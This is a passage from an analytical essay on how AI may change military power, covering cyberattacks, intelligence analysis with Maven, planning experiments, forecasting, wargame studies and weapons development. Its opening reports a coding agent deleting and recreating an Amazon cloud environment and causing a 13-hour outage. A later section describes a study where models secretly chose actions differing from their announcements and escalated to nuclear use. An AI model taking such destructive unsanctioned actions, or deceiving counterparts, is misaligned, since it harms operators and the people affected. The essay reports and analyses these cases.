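But AI can also reduce control. The Financial Times reported, according to Axios, that a coding agent took part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's staff could see what had happened in their own system and repair it, but an attacker whose agent made a similar choice inside a foreign power grid might not know what had gone wrong.

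### Ukraine after the 2022 invasion

Maschmeyer's study appeared before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an invasion that gave cyber operations a chance to support a full-scale war. Shortly before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian hackers attacked the American company Viasat's satellite internet network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. They broke into the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them. The damage spread to other European countries and cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines.

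The Viasat attack is the clearest public case of a cyberattack timed to coincide with an invasion, so such timing is possible. But even a well-timed cyberattack can fall far short of a military result. Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. A commander who expects an attack like this to cut off the enemy's communications needs to know in advance which other channels the enemy has, and that requires good intelligence about the whole force as well as skill with one network.

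In the first phase of the war, Russia also launched many wipers, simple programs that delete data. Smeets describes them as almost disposable, since Russian units could use one and quickly develop another. The units tried again to cut off part of Ukraine's electricity and failed. Later they turned to operations that support other forces, and reportedly broke into security cameras, whose pictures could help Russia use drones and other conventional weapons more effectively.

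Russia should have had an easier time than most attackers. Its hackers had years of practice in Ukrainian networks, and Smeets thinks they typically feel few legal or organisational constraints, so slow approval is unlikely to explain their modest results. CNAS blames those results on the long preparation that such attacks need. AI could shorten the preparation, but quicker preparation wouldn't have stopped Ukrainian engineers from switching a substation to manual control.

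Outsiders may also have missed some of what happened. Smeets points out that Ukraine and companies such as Microsoft published a lot about Russian operations early in the war and far less later. Still, the turn to cameras suggests that Russia found a use for hacking in which missiles or drones do the damage. The hacking operation needs only access to the cameras and someone to watch the pictures.

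### Why better hacking may not mean many more successes

When an operation needs several steps to go right, improving some of them has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose that an attack has five steps: getting in, learning the system, staying hidden, producing the intended effect, and doing so at the right moment. If each succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

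0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If AI raises the first two steps to 95%, the probability becomes

0.95² × 0.5³ ≈ 11%.

The attacker now succeeds more than three times as often, but still fails about eight times in nine. Even if AI made the first two steps certain to succeed, the whole attack would succeed only 12.5% of the time. These probabilities are made up, but in any such attack, the overall chance of success cannot exceed the combined chance of the steps that AI has not improved.

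An attacker who can choose among many targets has a large advantage. With 20 independent targets, AI raises the chance of at least one success from 47% to 91%. A state that wants to disrupt at least one port during a crisis, no matter which, would gain a lot from AI. A state that needs a particular radar switched off as its aircraft approach would gain much less, because successes against other targets would not help the pilots.

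Theft is easier than sabotage because it takes fewer steps: the spy does not have to damage anything or act at a particular minute. A spy who only has to get in, find the documents and stay hidden would succeed 12.5% of the time before the improvement and about 45% afterwards. Theft therefore benefits more directly from extra expert labour than any other cyber effect, although somebody still has to make use of the documents.

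### Disabling a hundred systems at once

Mitre's splendid first cyber strike is a far more demanding goal, because it has to disable the enemy's ability to hit back by cyberattack. Suppose that this ability depends on 100 systems, and that each attack has a 95% chance of working, independently of the rest. The chance of disabling all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

On average, five systems survive. For an even chance that none do, each attack would have to work about 99.3% of the time, a much higher rate than any record of real cyber operations would support.

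A cyber strike on a rival's hacking systems could be worthwhile even if a few of them survived. Five warheads that survived a nuclear strike could destroy five cities, while five surviving hacking systems might do damage that a government would accept. But disabling the systems might achieve less than expected, because the rival's hackers would still be alive, probably with copies of their tools, and could rent or borrow other computers. Unless they had prepared for this, they would lose some time and their existing access to targets. The attacker's forces would have to act before the hackers recovered.

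As in the nuclear case, the attacks would not really be independent, here because systems share flaws. If all 100 systems ran the same software and had the same flaw, the attack would work on all of them or none, and the chance of complete success would be 95%. If they fell into ten groups of ten, with a different flaw in each group, that chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An average of five systems would still survive in both cases, but because the failures would occur together, the attacker would be more likely to disable everything and also more likely to leave many systems untouched.

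Real networks do have such shared weaknesses. NotPetya reached thousands of organisations through one company's software update, and the Viasat attackers reached tens of thousands of modems through one management system. AI may be especially good at finding them, because it can search widely used software more thoroughly than people can. This makes a cyber strike on many targets more plausible than the 0.6% figure implies.

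But getting into many systems through the same flaw does not guarantee the same effect on each. Deleting data works on nearly any computer, so NotPetya could do the same thing everywhere. Damaging machinery or quietly corrupting a radar picture takes knowledge of each installation, even if one flaw gives access to all of them. A careful rival can also use different software in its most important systems, keep backups offline and practise working by hand. An attacker who relied on a single shared flaw could lose the whole strike if the rival happened to fix it the week before.

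## Intelligence: more analysis of the same information

Intelligence agencies have long collected more stolen documents, satellite photographs, intercepted calls and drone video than their staff can get through. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Washington think tank CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* adds that American military drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar does. A good model could help with this backlog almost at once, because it would work on material the agencies already hold. Agencies also lack information about whatever their rivals hide best, and faster reading helps much less with that.

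### From a question to a decision

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. A minister or commander asks a question, such as whether a neighbour is preparing to invade. The agency decides which satellites, spies or hackers might help answer it, and these collect raw material. Linguists then transcribe and translate recordings, and imagery specialists mark tanks in photographs. Analysts link the results to older records, judge what they mean and draft an assessment. The person who asked reads it, makes a decision and usually has new questions.

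Intelligence agencies use AI mainly between collecting information and making decisions. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for processing data and translating languages, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in an April talk that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expected AI assistants to help analysts with basic tasks but not to think for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he plans to put the assistants in all of the agency's analytic software within two years. These plans depend on getting suitable models onto classified networks.

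AI could save a lot of time in intelligence analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. With that split, by Amdahl's law, gathering data ten times faster would make the whole job about eight times faster, and even instant gathering would make it only about 33 times faster. Cukor's figures are an impression, and they leave out the wait for a satellite to pass overhead or for a commander to read the result. Still, software could take over a larger share of this work than of most military jobs.

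Speed could also change what agencies produce. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that agencies finish one report and move on to the next only because they could never manage anything more thorough. A model could revise an assessment whenever relevant information arrived.

### What reading everything would add

Suppose an agency reads 5% of what it collects. A model that read everything would multiply coverage by 20, the most possible. The number of useful discoveries would probably grow by less, because analysts don't choose their 5% at random. If the items they pick already contain half of everything useful, reading the rest would only double what they find.

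Linking records could bring larger gains. A hotel bill and a telephone number may mean nothing until somebody notices that they belong to the same person. With twenty times as many items, there are about 400 times as many pairs, far too many for people to check. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, has said that language models can find patterns over time among thousands of objects detected by other software.

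AI analysis is limited by the information an agency has collected. If the agency's sensors detect one in ten of a rival's missile movements, even a perfect analysis of the sensor data will find only those. AI might infer some of the others from fuel deliveries or road closures, but only if the agency has collected information about those. Neither collection nor analysis can reveal a decision that a leader has not yet made, such as whether to invade.

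### One real item in ten thousand

Reading more also produces more false alarms. Suppose that one intercepted message in 10,000 concerns a real plot, and that a model classifies 99% of the real ones and 99% of the harmless ones correctly. A million messages contain 100 real ones, of which the model flags 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

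99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The model is still useful because it cuts a million messages to about 10,100 and misses only one real plot. But analysts have to examine about a hundred alarms to find each plot, and after a long run of false alarms they may stop looking carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

A second, equally accurate model could check the alarms and raise the share that are real to about half, if its mistakes were independent of the first model's. But models trained on similar data will often misjudge the same messages. A different kind of evidence, such as a record of where the sender has been, would be a better check than a second model reading the same words. Linking records makes the false alarm problem worse because it adds pairs of records, most of which match by coincidence.

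A detector can also identify an object correctly while its users misjudge what it means, since detecting a vehicle doesn't establish whether the people in it are enemies. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the men in it. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

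### How well models do analysts' work

Published tests suggest that models are better at sorting material than at judging it. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on the daily work of a large company's threat analysts, who study who is attacking computer networks and how. The models had to pick out the relevant articles from a set of 488, follow up leads across 55 web addresses, and draft a report. Experts judged the results on criteria including factual accuracy and whether the stated confidence was appropriate. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of such systems, the models sorted articles adequately but did worse at each later stage. No model met the analysts' standard when it had to identify who was behind a complicated attack.

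John Borek and Seth Marcotte found a similar weakness when they rated reports by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the scale that US intelligence uses for its own analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models had trouble describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best at analysing alternatives, explaining why a finding mattered and arguing clearly. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time*, which covered 13 models' reasoning about data that changes over time, found that they also struggled to express uncertainty and to document how they reached their conclusions.

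A clearly argued but poorly sourced assessment is dangerous because readers notice the argument before the sourcing. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

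These results probably understate what the newest models can do, because the test by Chen and colleagues included models of GPT-4's class and left out agents that can search further and check their own work. But progress may be harder in intelligence analysis than in hacking. A break-in either works or fails, so a developer can train a model on the outcome. The truth about a foreign leader's intentions may come out years later or never, so developers have less to train on and agencies can't quickly tell whether a model's judgment is good.

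### Maven and the war with Iran

The largest known use of AI to analyse intelligence is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Project Maven. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer vision software recognises objects in the images and marks possible targets, and people check the labels. A language model lets users ask questions in ordinary English and suggests courses of action. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

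Steckler repeats an anonymous NGA official's claim that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 after Claude was added to the platform. No independent measurement supports these figures. An assessment of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This result fits the scarce-expert-labour argument, at least in exercises.

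Maven's growth also supports Horowitz's expectation that the military would find it easy to adopt. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on growth claims by its maker, Palantir. All US combatant commands now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Using Maven, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief told a conference that they struck 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If the NGA official's figures are right, Maven could have kept up with that pace without a language model. After the first day, something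 other than analysis seems to have limited the pace, perhaps aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

Steckler judges that these systems greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. He likens counting the targets struck to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

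The supply of targets also mattered. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, advised ending a two-week bombing campaign around the strait, partly because his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) adds that a fifth of the targets designated for the earlier, larger campaign remained, so there were still targets in the country as a whole. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) describes a new list that included underground facilities and dispersed mobile missile launchers, most of them much harder to find, follow and destroy than those American forces had already hit.

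Mobile launchers are also the hardest test of the idea that AI could find a nuclear rival's weapons in data the United States already has. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported on a Senate hearing about a confidential CIA assessment, which reportedly estimated that Iran had kept more than three quarters of its mobile launchers and missiles after six weeks of bombing. Cooper told the senators that the published numbers were not accurate. If the CIA was right, the best-equipped user of AI targeting failed to eliminate the launchers of a much weaker country. But some launchers may have survived because American bombs could not destroy the tunnels they were in, even though American forces had located those tunnels, and that would not be a failure of analysis.

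The war showed that a military can produce many times more targets than before and still not get what it wants. Faster analysis may still have helped, since nobody can say how the war would have gone without Maven.

### When the warning is already in the files

The political scientist Richard Betts gave a general reason to expect this in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that the worst intelligence failures seldom come from the people who collect information, sometimes come from the analysts, and most often come from the leaders who receive the analysis. Leaders are busy and have their own beliefs, and the evidence is usually ambiguous enough to fit those beliefs. More analysis would not fix that, and it might make it easier for a leader to find a report they agree with.

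AI could still reduce delays in analysis. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recalls that Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, regarded an assessment as useless if it came too late or had no bearing on a decision. If a model answers in minutes, fewer assessments will arrive too late, but decision-makers may not act on them.

A strike on the first day of the Iran war involved several of these problems. American missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military compound. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, which dates from the 1980s. Staff reviewed the building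 several more times but did not update the database.

The targeting software had also warned commanders more generally that some Iranian records were out of date, but they approved strikes anyway because they wanted to move quickly, according to a CNN report cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch old or conflicting intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of this comes from unnamed officials.

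The agencies already had information about the school. Commercial satellite images showed a fence between it and the base years before the attack, and an analyst had noticed the change. Better software could have passed on the 2019 note or compared the database with public maps, and in June the Pentagon began an AI project to do similar work. Such software could save considerable time, since staff who began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017 took more than a year to finish the critical ones. But the commanders went ahead despite the alerts, which is the kind of failure Betts described.

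Faster analysis may have made that failure more likely. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts have 144 minutes of labour for each target at 100 targets a day, and less than three minutes at 5,000. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up such errors.

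### Opponents who know a machine is watching

A rival can also create misleading evidence on purpose, which the false-alarm calculation did not account for. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, and cloaks that hide body heat. If an army puts out nine good decoys for every real launcher, nine in ten of the launchers a detector finds will be fake, however well it did in tests without decoys.

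Dover's *The impact of large language models on intelligence* describes even the most sophisticated systems as highly vulnerable to this sort of manipulation. A rival that can buy or download a similar model can test its decoys on that model before using them. If one model reads everything an agency collects, a trick that works on it may work everywhere, whereas a hundred human analysts would probably not all make the same mistake.

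AI also helps the other side detect deception. A plywood launcher may look right in a photograph but give off no heat, send no radio messages and receive no fuel. A system that compares all of this evidence makes a convincing fake more expensive to produce. But it needs several kinds of intelligence collection, so a country with only photographs would gain little from it.

### Whether AI also brings in new information

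The calculation with the factor of 20 treats the amount of material as fixed, but over time agencies would collect more if they could use more. An official on a US Navy AI task force said the service captures only tiny percentages of the data its warships produce. If models made such data useful, navies would keep more of it. Agencies would also have more reason to buy commercial satellite images, shipping records and the location data that companies gather from mobile phones if they could search them.

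Agencies' archives also contain old recordings in languages that few of their staff speak and captured papers that nobody has indexed. This material is effectively new information once a model can search it. Cyber theft adds more, and AI helps agencies both get into more networks and read what they take. Faster analysis can also direct further collection. A drone may be able to follow a launcher if a model detects it in an image within minutes, but the launcher will have gone by the time an analyst finds it the next day.

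This is a good objection to any fixed limit on the gain, but most of the new material comes from what people do in the open or protect badly. A careful government discusses its war plans in closed rooms and encrypts its messages. Breaking the encryption would open a new source, as it did for the codebreakers of the Second World War, but skill at reading and summarising does not enable a model to do that.

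If two states have the same AI model, the one with more satellites, intercepts and stolen files will gain more from it, and those take years to build up. A state that gets the model first can keep this advantage even after a rival gets an equivalent model a few months later, but it will no longer be better at analysis. A short lead in AI therefore matters most for work that an agency needs to do only once, such as searching its archives. The agency could finish that search within a lead of several months, and the rival could not protect documents it had already lost. Much of what the search found would be out of date, such as ship positions, which change within hours, but a weapon design or a spy's identity can stay valuable for years.

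## Strategic planning and advice to commanders

Once a commander knows roughly what the enemy has and where it is, someone must decide what to do. This includes producing workable plans quickly, forecasting what other people will do, and choosing a strategy against an opponent who adapts. AI's record varies across these tasks, as does the difficulty of measuring it. A staff can check a plan's fuel and timings in minutes and score a forecast within months, but it may never learn whether it chose the best strategy.

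### Drafting plans

The US Air Force has run a series of planning experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for one part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares the results with those of crews working without the tools.

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that human staff drew up three options in about 16 minutes, while AI tools drew up ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, as saying the machines were 16 times faster, so the size of the gain depends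 heavily on what the Air Force counts.

Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

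Such errors matter less if an officer can catch them. Suppose 70% of a tool's recommendations are valid, as in one case from DASH-2. If the errors are independent, an officer who checks three options has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of finding at least one valid plan. But the errors may not be independent, since a tool that fails to account for cloud in one option will probably do so in all three. Checking also takes time. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, an officer would need five hours to check the options for one problem, so the extra options help only if the software also ranks them well.

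In September 2025, DASH-3 set broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

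The Air Force set these problems and judged the answers itself. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and took them outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had converted the whole briefing package into a form its software could use. The experiment therefore compared a carefully prepared tool with people working outside their speciality. Ohlund also said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

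Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If all 13 took equal time, doing one of them instantly would make the whole process only about 8% faster. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for three functions in one experiment. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tools. He spoke before the Air Force had finished analysing the data, but his experience suggests that the gain grows as tools cover more of the process.

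The closest thing to an outside check covers planning in general, and its results are less favorable. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads everything about a crisis and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each of ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some of which were incomplete or contradicted one another. Another AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. The best model met 62% of the requirements.

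Under the main test conditions, the models' briefs met 58% of the requirements based on a fact stated in one document, but only 33% of those that called for judgment. The models were especially weak at anticipating what the commander would have to decide and what information those decisions would require. About six in ten failures were omissions, which a busy reader is less likely to notice than a false statement.

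No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows how a good staff would score. A planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so even a flawed draft could save a lot of time. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a smaller test with a similar mix of speed and error. A model running without a network connection answered eight of ten questions on air force doctrine correctly in about seven minutes. Four analysts took 15 to 42 minutes, but three of them got everything right.

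In MA-Bench, the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief about one crisis and four of the five about another. A staff that relied on a commercial model could lose the model's help during a real crisis unless it had arranged for different safeguards.

### Forecasting what others will do

AI has made faster progress at forecasting. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said professional forecasters were still ahead, but AI might overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial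 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that cup.

Some forecasters dispute the claim of parity. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human predictions from 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines competed on the same questions, but a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the results. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The best systems and the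 best people are now probably close enough that neither is reliably ahead.

A pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026) raises a more important doubt for military use. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price. Commanders have no market price to start from when predicting where an enemy division will move next.

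Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will negotiate if they blockade its ports. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still think they are worse than top superforecasters. These questions are hard partly because a condition can be a symptom as well as a cause. Governments tend to blockade states that are already close to war, so war may often follow blockades even if blockades don't cause it.

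AI forecasts could be useful even if they only match those of the best human forecasters, because such people are scarce. One AI system answered a question in five minutes for $8, when a human team might have needed weeks and thousands of dollars. A staff could ask hundreds of such questions and update the answers daily. But a lead over rivals would be hard to keep, since companies already sell the service. One of them, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and people are already close to that limit. That prediction will have failed if AI scores keep rising well past the human level over the next year or two.

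### A guessing game

When the opponent is also trying to be unpredictable, better forecasting may not help at all. Suppose that an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road, and that the defender has enough reserves to block only one. The attack fails on the blocked road and succeeds on the other. The defender secretly tosses a fair coin to decide which road to block. If the attacker goes north with probability p, the chance of success is

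p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

whatever p is. Even a perfect planner who knew all about the defender's army and methods would win only half the time, because nothing in that knowledge reveals how the coin landed. One half is the value of this game, meaning the result that each side can guarantee itself by playing well. Weisiger relies on this reasoning when he argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. The defender doesn't need AI to hold the attacker to that value. A coin is enough.

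The argument assumes that the defender randomises, but real defenders make mistakes. If a general blocks the northern road 70% of the time out of habit, a planner who notices can go south and win 70% of the time. Some choices are also hard to randomise or hide. An army can't move its fortifications every night, and satellite images may show which way the reserves went.

A better planner may also find an option that nobody else considered. Suppose it discovers a third road through a forest. Attacks by that road will succeed every time until the defender thinks of it too. Even then, a defender who can block only one of the three roads will stop one attack in three, so the attacker's chance of success rises from ½ to ⅔. Better planning could therefore help, most of all against an unimaginative enemy, though an enemy with a similar model could look for the third road as well.

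Exploiting a habit is risky, because the opponent may be displaying it on purpose.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives an example of that risk. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

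Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six and GPT-5.2 lost all four, but with a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record when it predicted a conventional mobilisation on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

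The models also escalated readily. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. Such an adviser would be dangerous in a real crisis because, unlike in the guessing game, both sides can lose and a small concession may suit both.

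But the models were playing characters in a contest with a winner, which may have encouraged them to keep fighting. They did not play against humans, and newer models may behave differently. The study shows that some models will escalate in this kind of game, but it gives little evidence about what they would advise a government that asked how to avoid a war.

An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and, as Payne summarises it, found the models significantly more aggressive. The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and the models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models Payne tested described their rivals' styles quite well, so that last weakness may be fading. Sensitivity to framing would be a serious fault in an adviser,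 since two officers could describe the same crisis differently and get opposite recommendations.

### What peacetime cannot test

Showing that a model is a better strategist than a general would take many contests. A tester needs about 200 comparable contests to distinguish a planner who wins 60% of the time from one who wins half, assuming a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. No state fights that many comparable wars, but officers can gather good evidence about small tactical decisions, because an air force can simulate 200 raids and an army at war may fly 200 drone missions in a short time.

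Wargames are the usual substitute for real war. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that a senior Air Force official predicts AI will transform them. Cheaper games would give planners more practice and might uncover options they had missed. But the simulated enemy acts on its designers' assumptions, so a model could become excellent at beating an enemy unlike any real one. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated opponent could find, and that opponent would have good reason to hide what it found until a war.

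The Pentagon also does less testing than it could. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, only about 2% of AI benchmarking studies concern defence, and most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has ordered new models to be deployed within a month, far ahead of independent testing, and that the office that was developing its testing procedures has lost staff.

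### Advice that a leader cannot check

Officers may reject good advice from a machine. In a test several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Experience can build trust. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more when she found that some of their plans were "about 80% solutions" she could build on. She could judge those plans herself, but a president can't do the same with a prediction of how a rival government will react to an ultimatum.

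Astral Codex Ten admits to a similar reluctance. Two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, backed by checks on data centres. The blogger, who had hoped for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but a leader could say the same about any unwelcome forecast. Leaders who follow only the advice they already agree with gain little from a better adviser, but following all of it means acting on errors that nobody has found. Before the Minab strike, for example, staff relied too heavily on Maven.

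A leader could reasonably give more weight to an adviser with a good record, but building that record uses up part of a government's lead. A government with a one-year lead would use eight months of it if it waited for two four-month forecasting seasons before relying on a model. Developers can shorten the wait by giving a model only the information available before some past event and scoring its prediction. This works for questions with known answers, but it can't show whether a different strategy would have won a past war, because nobody knows how the enemy would have responded.

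## Weapons research: faster design, slower testing and production

Even the best plan is limited by the weapons a military already owns. AI could help to develop better ones, and Aschenbrenner assumes in his comparison with the Gulf War that it would do so within a few years. But a new missile or aircraft goes through many stages between the first idea and regular use, several of them in workshops and on test ranges.

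| Stage | Thinking | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Deciding what the weapon must do | Observing enemy forces |
| Basic research | Forming theories, planning experiments | Making and measuring materials |
| Design | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Simulation | Nearly all of it | Measurements to check the model |
| Prototype | Planning the build, diagnosing faults | Obtaining parts and assembling them |
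| Trials | Planning tests, analysing results | Flights and firings |
| Production | Planning the factory and its supplies | Tooling, materials and assembly |
| Fielding | Writing manuals and training courses | Delivery, and practice by crews |

Weapons trials include a lot of planning and analysis. *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (Fox, Boito and colleagues, RAND, 2004) divides a test into five steps: setting objectives, analysing what to expect, running the test, analysing the results and reporting them. Only running the test requires an aircraft or a missile. AI could shorten the gaps between flights by speeding up the other four steps, but the flights would still be necessary.

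### Why major weapons take so long

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO expects the average to rise further because several programmes are postponing intermediate milestones while keeping their old delivery dates.

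Such averages depend on when the counting starts. A common measure runs from the decision to begin full engineering development until the first unit can use the weapon. *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times* (Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues, 2015), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found that development times had not grown on average since 1980 by that measure. But the measure leaves out the years before engineering begins. Most of the six programmes the study examined were meant to meet needs that the military had first stated between 2004 and 2010, and most were not due to enter service until 2020 or later. The study concluded that the threats would arrive several years before the weapons meant to counter them.

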